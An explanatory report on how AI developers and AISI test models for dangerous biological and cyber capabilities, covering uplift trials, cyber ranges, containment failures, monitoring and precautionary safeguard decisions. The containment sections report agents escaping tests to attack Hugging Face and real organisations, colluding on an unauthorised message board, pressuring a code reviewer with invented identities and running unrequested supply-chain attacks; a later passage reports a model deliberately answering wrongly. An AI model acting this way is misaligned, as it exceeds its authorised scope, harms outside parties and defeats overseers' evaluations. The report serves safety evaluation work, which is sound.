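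Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when it is wrong. A written test doesn't measure this problem, because a marker rather than the user identifies the wrong answers.

In Anthropic's trials, even scientists with doctorates, who worked faster and wrote better procedures with AI than with the internet alone, still made an error in every procedure that would have caused the experiment to fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, expects people with advanced degrees to gain more than novices, but the cyber trial is weak evidence of the opposite. Torres thinks there are still no good data on whether laboratory experience or skill with AI matters more.

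The findings of Rodriguez and colleagues make the small uplift in 2025 less reassuring about later models. They do not show how much a 2026 model would help, because a successful experiment takes more than better advice. If more people completed DNA assembly, more would reach virus production, where they might fail for other reasons.

### Small gains over many steps

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that a bioweapon requires many things to go right in sequence, from obtaining materials to growing, testing and deploying the organism. If there are seven independent steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is:

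0.5⁷ = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

Olvera concludes that an unskilled attacker's chances would remain extremely low even if AI made some of the steps easier. But small gains at every step multiply, as in the 32-step cyberattack. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 60 per cent, the whole attack would succeed 2.8 per cent of the time (0.6⁷). That is 3.6 times as often as before, although each step is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed.

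Such a small gain is hard to detect at any one step. By the formula above, a trial would need about 385 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. A series of smaller trials could find no significant uplift at any step even if the overall risk had increased substantially.

The gain multiplies across the seven steps only if AI helps with all of them. If AI raised the chance of success at just one step from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent. The laboratory trial suggests that real gains are uneven. If AI had made success 1.42 times as likely at each of the three core tasks, and the tasks were independent, people would have been about 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. The researchers' statistical model estimates that they were only 1.32 times as likely to do so.

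Attackers can retry and differ in skill, so the 0.8 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance of a real attack. If an attacker could try each step twice, with a 50 per cent chance each time, the chance of completing all seven steps would rise to 13 per cent. If instead half of all attackers had a 90 per cent chance at each step and the other half had a 10 per cent chance, the average at the first step would still be 50 per cent, but 24 per cent of attackers would complete all seven, nearly all of them from the skilled half.

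Olvera argues that retrying would be harder outside a trial because biological materials spoil, equipment breaks, and someone working in secret can't easily call a technician or order replacements. Participants in the Active Site trial had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and no need to hide.

### Can uplift trials calibrate cheaper tests?

Developers want to know how much practical help a model with a given score on a written test would provide. Uplift trials are the obvious way to find out, and the regression from benchmark scores to uplift discussed earlier depends on them. To calibrate a test properly, researchers would need to run trials on several generations of models, using the same practical tasks each time.

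The Active Site trial is the only large uplift trial in a biology laboratory so far, and its participants could switch freely between models. It therefore provides about one data point on how test scores relate to practical uplift. Models from mid-2025, the best of which outscored most virologists on written questions, gave novices at most a modest uplift on the trial's tasks, so a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test was not enough to show a large practical uplift. The trial can't show whether uplift is still modest when a model scores 60 per cent, or at what score it becomes dangerous.

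Models have also changed faster than researchers can run trials. Hindustan Times reports that four frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared during the six months Active Site took to publish its results. Torres says these models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. Developers should therefore not use the 2025 result as a reason to skip tests on their current models.

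Even a trial of the latest models would be a proxy for real harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and set the tasks separately, so participants did not have to carry their own products from one task to the next. The virus was harmless and, according to Olvera, simpler than influenza. These choices could make the trial overstate what a novice could achieve in secret. The trial could also understate the danger, because a determined attacker might work for longer than its 156 hours, get more practice with AI or have expert help.

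This trial, like most other tests, doesn't cover what happens after someone has made a pathogen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, but could have killed hundreds if the cult had spread the liquid as a fine mist. A model that helped attackers spread an agent could be dangerous even if it provided no uplift in the laboratory. Researchers can't test the whole process, because making components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

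For now, only judgement can connect laboratory uplift to the risk of an attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found an uplift of 5. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, especially since the forecasters had expected a much larger uplift than the trial found.

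The conversations from the trial may be more useful than its headline result for improving cheap tests, because they show what novices asked, what they left out and where they went wrong. Testers could put the same questions to each new model and check whether its advice would have solved the novice's problem. This test would match novices' needs much more closely than one written by experts, and it would cost far less than another trial.

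Testers would still have to validate it. Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Before the results are known, developers could publish predictions of how many people will complete each step, based on the new models' advice and their scores on existing tests. The trial would then show which kind of test predicted practical success better, at least for a harmless virus.

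## Where can a capability be probed without exposure?

Proxy tasks and uplift trials are safe because testers leave out the dangerous part. Testers can also keep the dangerous part and run the test in a closed setting. A good closed setting lets the model attempt the real task, or something very close to it, while preventing exposure, which happens when dangerous outputs or actions reach people or systems outside the test.

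Under EU chemicals law, a company can skip some tests if it shows that people will have almost no contact with the substance. For AI models, low exposure instead makes it acceptable to run the test. Both arguments fail if something gets out, as happened several times during cyber tests in 2026.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a network of virtual computers on which people or models can practise attacks. The computers run real software, so breaking into them takes much the same skills as breaking into ordinary ones, but they belong to a fictional company and hold made-up data.

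AISI's 32-step attack takes place on a range called The Last Ones. It runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

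In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference could be luck, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 7 to 65 per cent for the older version and from 26 to 88 per cent for the newer one. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, provides better evidence of progress. The older version never completed it, but AISI found that the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. The older version's failure had shown little about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary office computers.

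Both ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has much stronger protection. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, and it predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had got in. The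 results below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

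Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, but there is little doubt that both Astra models can do this task. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

It is less clear how well the models would do against a real company. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI security team to respond to an attack. AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature that did not work well on virtual machines. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But leaving out neglected old systems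 probably made the intrusion harder, since such systems usually help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting past the outer defences. The mistake made the test easier, but it put nobody at risk because AISI had run every attempt without internet access. AISI plans to fix this and to test future models from both inside and outside the network.

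### A simulated internet

Some attacks reach beyond the target's own network. In a supply-chain attack, for example, the attacker hides harmful code in software that other people install. To test for this ability in a closed setting, testers also have to simulate part of the internet, including the programmers a model might try to deceive.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, and tested the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and some still occurred after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra often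 asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

These percentages depend on both what a model can do and what it tends to do. GPT-5.5 may have been unable to carry out the attack, or it may never have tried, so its score of zero is not good evidence that it lacks the skill. The percentages also depend on how the simulated programmers behave. If they accept suspicious code more readily than real programmers would, the test will overstate the danger.

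AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of simulated tests. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better than it would in the real world because it recognises a test, or worse because it treats the people in the simulation as fictional. These signs are hard to hide. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

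### How tests got out in 2026

OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber test in July and attacked Hugging Face. They exploited several security flaws, including one that was previously unknown, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

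The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems without permission. The models were doing practice exercises in an outside company's test environment, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

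Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate may understate how often a model misuses an internet connection when it has one, because most of those runs may have had none. A better estimate would require knowing how many runs had a connection.

In AISI's own incident, agents had live internet access by design, not through an escape or an accidental connection. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI gave them this access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It ran one challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

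Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The 21 per cent is therefore only a rough guide to how often a single isolated agent would take such actions.

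In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI gives several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the open internet against outsiders, because earlier models had not seemed to need that warning. OpenAI says the prompt identified which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. The two accounts are consistent if the prompt set limits within the range but did not mention the rest of the internet.

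Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. He thought it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets, given that the filters were also off. His criticism is largely fair, since AISI admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

None of the three organisations was watching closely enough to stop the first harmful action. AISI came closest, as its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff shut down every run within an hour.

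Cyber tests are also unusually hard to contain because the skill they measure is the one a model needs to escape. In later tests, OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a web browser's sandbox and take full control of a hardened operating system. A sandbox strong enough for last year's models may therefore be too weak for a new one, and testers can't tell from earlier models whether it is. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Testers could run it on a new model before any other cyber test, provided the machines have no physical connection to the internet.

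### What testers halted, and when they resumed

All three organisations stopped some of their work after these incidents. The table draws on Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

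| Organisation | What it halted | For how long | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research use of its most advanced models with code execution or tools that could reach the internet | Varied; much of it was still on hold in mid-August | Stronger isolation, tighter network limits, continuous security testing, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning of models intended for release | Two weeks | The same |
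| Anthropic | External cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, until late August | Automatic blocking of escape attempts and unexpected internet access |
| Anthropic | Internal cyber tests | Briefly | The same |
| AISI | Its highest-risk cyber tests | About two months, until around 1 October | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, redesigned tests |

OpenAI reviewed each type of work before letting it resume, and prioritized safety research. Its new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

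An hour may be too long to wait before intervening. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so in an hour it could complete nearly a fifth of an attack on a well-protected network. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

But blocking can also distort the test. If the system stops a model that was using an unusual but permitted method, the run may look like a failure and make the model seem less capable than it is. Testers should report blocked runs separately from failed ones.

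AISI used to give agents internet access in its cyber ranges by default, but now requires staff to justify it. It also checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It still wants its ranges to be realistic, so it is building controls that allow some connections and block others. For many tests, it would be simpler to install the tools on the range beforehand and disconnect it from the internet. The model could not then look for other tools, as a real attacker could, but a good selection would keep this loss small.

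While a test is paused, developers and governments have to either rely on partial evidence about new models or wait. A simulated internet can provide some of the missing evidence. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks on 28 September, a few days before it announced that it could resume most of its testing.

Other governments are also interested in how testers contain models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files. The Australian government's cyber security website now has guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

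### Secure laboratories

The closest biological equivalent of a cyber range is a high-containment laboratory. Its sealed rooms, filtered air and strict rules about what may leave can contain a dangerous organism, but a novice who managed to make a lethal pathogen there with a model's help would still leave knowing how to make it.

Such a laboratory would also be a poor place to test a novice. Nobody could responsibly let an untrained person work there alone, and the training and supervision needed for safety would teach the novice some of the skills the model was supposed to provide. Making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

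A laboratory can safely test parts of the process. Researchers can use a harmless organism, as Hong and colleagues did. They can ask trained scientists to follow a model's instructions exactly, which shows whether the advice works but not whether a novice could use it. They can also give different steps to different groups, so nobody learns the whole procedure.

The risk of a whole procedure is hard to work out from tests of its separate steps. Suppose there are five steps, and 80 per cent of people succeed at each one with a model's help. The share who would complete all five could be 33 per cent if success at each step is independent (0.8⁵), 80 per cent if the same people succeed every time, or zero if each person fails at exactly one step.

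Biological work done entirely on a computer is much easier to contain. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool gives less protection, because someone could use an agent to build a copy. Testers can run this experiment in full on a disconnected computer and delete the result.

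The UK AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in autumn 2026, faces the same limits with dangerous organisms, but it could repeat the same harmless laboratory tasks with each new generation of models. Testers need this repetition to calibrate written tests.

### Classified testing

Some tests depend on information that governments keep secret, such as the details of old weapons programmes. OpenAI believes that nobody can fully study nuclear capabilities outside a classified setting. The EU's Code of Practice lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its testing methods, along with benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations.

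People with security clearance could build such a proxy by writing two versions of a test, one using secret material and one using only public information. They could run both on several models in a closed network and publish only how closely the scores agreed. If they agreed closely, testers without clearance could use the public version with more confidence. The secret version would still provide only partial evidence, but it would be harder and more relevant than a test outsiders could write.

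Testing a company's model on classified questions requires moving either the questions or the model. If officials send the questions to the company's ordinary servers, the questions leave the closed network. If the company gives the government a copy of the model, it has to trust officials to protect the copy from theft, and officials also need enough computing power to run it.

Secrecy also keeps results from people who could use or challenge them. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. CAISI kept testing models internally. As a civilian agency, it had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers,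 but analysts thought such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

Some results were still published. In July, AISI released a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. That month the White House also finalised voluntary tests of whether leading American models can hack real systems. The Space Lab points out that the White House had not explained what the tests measure or how it would report the results. If the public hears only that a model passed, outsiders cannot tell whether the task was hard, whether the testers elicited the model's full ability, or whether the result applies to a later version.

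Governments also need access to the models, and AISI and other foreign testers can't count on getting it. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it on 1 September. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the newest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He also acknowledged that a country that relies on others' technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

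### Benchmarks with secret answers

Testers can keep a benchmark's questions and answers private so that nobody can train a model on them or use them to guide an attack. This protects the testers' information but doesn't contain what the model writes or does.

Hashing lets testers hide a benchmark's answers even from the people who run it. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but working backwards from the string to the text is impractical. Testers publish the questions with a hash of each correct answer, and anyone can hash a model's answer to see whether it matches.

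Hashing an answer doesn't hide it if there are few possible answers. With four options, anyone can hash all four and see which one matches. A computer that tries a billion possibilities a second would get through every 12-digit number in about 17 minutes, but would need hundreds of billions of years to get through every string of 20 letters. However, the answer to a scientific question is rarely random, and an expert may narrow it down to a short list.

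Hashing also requires an exact match. The hash of "5" is completely different from the hash of "five", so a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. This makes hashing unsuitable for open-ended questions about laboratory work, which experts have to mark by hand. Those questions come closer to testing the help a novice would need.

Hashed answers also help in cyber tests, because a model that breaks into the scoring system finds only the hashes and can't copy the answers. It might still find a way to change its score, and the Hugging Face attack showed how far agents may go to learn how a test works. The scoring system should therefore be on a separate machine that the model can't reach.

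Private questions also become less private with use. If testers can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer could record every question. The testers must then either write new questions or trust the developer not to train its next model on the old ones.

### Looking at a model's internal activations

When a model processes text, it calculates a large set of numbers called activations. Testers with access to them can train a probe, a simple program that uses the activations to classify what the model is processing. A basic probe calculates a weighted sum:

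score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Each h is an activation, and each w is a weight learned from labelled examples. The constant b shifts the score. The probe puts the text in one group if the score is above zero and in the other if it is below.

Testers could look for dangerous knowledge by showing a model correct and incorrect descriptions of a laboratory step and training a probe to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new descriptions, the model probably has some information about which ones are right. The model does not have to write anything dangerous, and the method may work even if the model would refuse to answer a question or pretend not to know.

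A positive result can mislead, because the correct descriptions might be longer or more technical and the probe might have learned to detect those differences. Testers can reduce this problem by making the correct and incorrect descriptions as similar as possible, but they then need a collection of accurate descriptions, which is itself hazardous. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may represent the knowledge in a way that a simple probe can't detect. Even a perfect probe for knowledge would not show whether the model can plan and complete a long task.

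OpenAI uses the same kind of information to monitor models as they work. Its activation classifiers check every token a model produces and refer possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. This second check is necessary because, with so many tokens, even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a hypothetical rate of one false alarm per million tokens would produce about 73 in a single run.

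### Why cyber attacks are easier to simulate than biological ones

Testers can simulate almost all of a cyberattack because its target is software. A virtual computer responds to an attack much as a physical one does. Testers can make a fresh copy for every run and delete it afterwards, so a successful attack leaves no damaged system. They can also add much of what these simulations lack. In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

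AISI also said it would track how AI-assisted tests perform on real systems. Companies often pay security experts to try to break into their networks, and testers could compare a model's results in these authorised tests with its results on a range. The comparison would show how much the range overstates or understates the model's ability, which would be a much better basis for extrapolation than expert judgement alone.

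No computer simulation can yet show whether a novice would keep a cell culture alive or notice that an experiment had gone wrong. To test this, researchers need real people, materials and time. They also have to stop well short of making a dangerous organism, so they can't calibrate their tests against the real task in the same way.

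## What should be decided when the evidence stays incomplete?

Testers cannot safely run an entire bioweapons task, even in a closed setting. A developer may therefore have a model with high scores on proxy tasks, an inconclusive uplift trial, and no way to determine before release whether the model has the dangerous capability. The developer can treat the capability as absent and release the model with its usual safeguards, treat it as present and add stronger safeguards, or run the direct test anyway and accept the risk.

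### The three choices in numbers

Suppose strong safeguards cost 1 if the model turns out not to need them, through blocked research, lost sales and extra work. A dangerous capability that the developer misses costs 50, over and above what the safeguards would have cost, and the safeguards would have prevented all of that harm. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, the average costs are:

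cost of treating it as absent = 50 × p

cost of treating it as present = 1 × (1 − p)

The two expected losses are equal when p is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Above that, the developer loses less on average by presuming the capability is present. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 5 from treating it as absent and 0.9 from treating it as present.

A perfect test would save the developer that 0.9, because the developer would then add safeguards only to a model that needs them. The test is therefore worth running only if its cost and expected harm total less than 0.9. A 3 per cent chance of an accident with a harm of 50 gives an expected harm of 1.5, so the developer should skip the test and assume the model has the capability. Even a free test would be worth running only if the accident risk were below 1.8 per cent.

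In some tests an accident can happen only if the model succeeds, as when a novice tries to make a pathogen with its help. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of success, one success in five leads to an accident, and an accident does 50 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1, which is still slightly too much.

Real tests sometimes miss a capability that is present. Suppose a test detects the capability in 80 per cent of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If the probability was 10 per cent beforehand, a clean result lowers it to about 2.2 per cent. That is still above the 2 per cent line, so the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result, and running the test would be a waste of money. A test that detects 90 per cent would lower the probability to 1.1 per cent after a clean result and save 0.4 on average.

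Researchers may also have to skip a direct test for legal reasons. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens, to show that they could evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The team never made any of the sequences to check that they worked, after being warned that doing so might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons".

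### How the costs change the answer

If needless safeguards do harm N and a missed capability does harm M, it is better to assume the capability is present once its probability exceeds N / (N + M). The table applies this threshold to a capability with a probability of 10 per cent.

| Cost of needless safeguards | Cost of a missed capability | Presume the capability above | Better choice at 10% without a test | Most that a perfect test is worth |
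|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17% | Treat as absent | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 2% | Treat as present | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Treat as present | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 9% | Treat as present | 4.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 33% | Treat as absent | 5 |

A risky test is rarely worth running when safeguards are a small burden, because the developer loses little by presuming the capability is present. When the response is a large burden, such as a long pause in development, the developer has much more to gain from knowing the answer. In the last two rows, the test with a 3 per cent chance of an accident causing a loss of 50 becomes worth running if its other downsides are small.

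The assumption that safeguards prevent all the harm is too generous. If they prevented only half, the 2 per cent threshold would rise to about 4 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, presuming the capability would give an expected loss of 3.4, still lower than the 5 expected without that presumption, but most of the 3.4 would be harm that the safeguards failed to prevent. The developer might then do better to delay release or restrict who can use the model. Hindustan Times suggests this for any model that shows a big jump in dangerous biological skill, at least until someone measures how much it helps people.

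Nobody has measured these losses, and p is a matter of judgement, but the developer only needs to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. With losses of 1 and 50, the threshold is about 2 per cent. Even the "very low" uncertainty that Cronin and Schultz expect regulators to want from read-across could leave a 5 per cent chance of error, which is more than twice the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

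A precautionary designation treats a model as having a dangerous capability because its developer could not show that the capability was absent. Anthropic made one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that reached this threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it.

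Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related proxy tasks, including tasks on acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time, found that it had improved less, and judged that it did not approach the threshold. Anthropic also ruled out the need for the next, stricter level of protection for Opus 4.

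The evidence was only part of the reason, because after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next leading model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were needed and to practice running them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold and this one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that several recent improvements could together take a model across the threshold, even if each looked minor. This is a good way to handle small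 updates that each seem too minor to justify a full assessment.

The results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on correcting faulty laboratory procedures. It answered four of SecureBio's ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused thought it could help graduate students considerably, but they also found mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

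None of this shows that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, but an estimate below 2 per cent would be hard to defend. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although the company couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision to apply the safeguards as an example for other developers.

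### GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

OpenAI first applied the High level to cyber attack in February 2026, with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past attacks that caused severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced flaws that an attacker can use, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid detection. OpenAI has a benchmark for each skill and considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level.

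GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had reached High. The table compares some of its results with those of two earlier models that OpenAI had not rated High. The last three rows come from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in web applications | 90% | 87% | – |
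| Attacks on simulated networks | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 11 |
| Network attack exercises | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The improvement on simulated networks is the best evidence for the designation, although OpenAI counts a network as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The web application test is weaker evidence because the two models are only three percentage points apart, or about three of the 102 attempts (34 challenges with three attempts each). OpenAI uses this test to measure consistency, which it says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked.

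Irregular's results do not clearly favour GPT-5.3-Codex over GPT-5.2 Thinking, which matched or beat it in all three categories, though Irregular used different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a harder set that required planning and adapting an attack over many stages. The evidence therefore fell far short of proving a dangerous capability, and OpenAI did not claim to have proved one.

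OpenAI also builds some caution into its scoring. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal as a success, so a model can't appear harmless just by declining to answer. This doesn't help if a model deliberately gives a wrong answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave deliberately wrong answers to questions on subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release.

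OpenAI doesn't presume that a model has every dangerous capability. In the same document, it ruled out the High level for AI self-improvement because the model scored too low on research engineering tasks.

OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding of Critical for Astra. The first announcement, in August 2026, rested on early tests and expert assessments, and OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also produced complete attacks on a hardened browser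 and operating system.

This was close to a direct test, and it gave OpenAI much stronger evidence than it had for the other two models. OpenAI also sensibly treated Astra as potentially Critical before running the later tests. It isolated the test environments and limited tools and network access, which reduced the chance of an accident during those tests. A developer that can contain a test can therefore presume a model has the capability before testing for it, as OpenAI did only weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

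### What ruled out Anthropic's higher threshold?

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty".

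A developer can assess a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. But the strongest model needs evidence of its own, and easy tests can no longer provide it. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, says that the model had reached the top of the scale on many concrete tests, so Anthropic had to rely on judgement.

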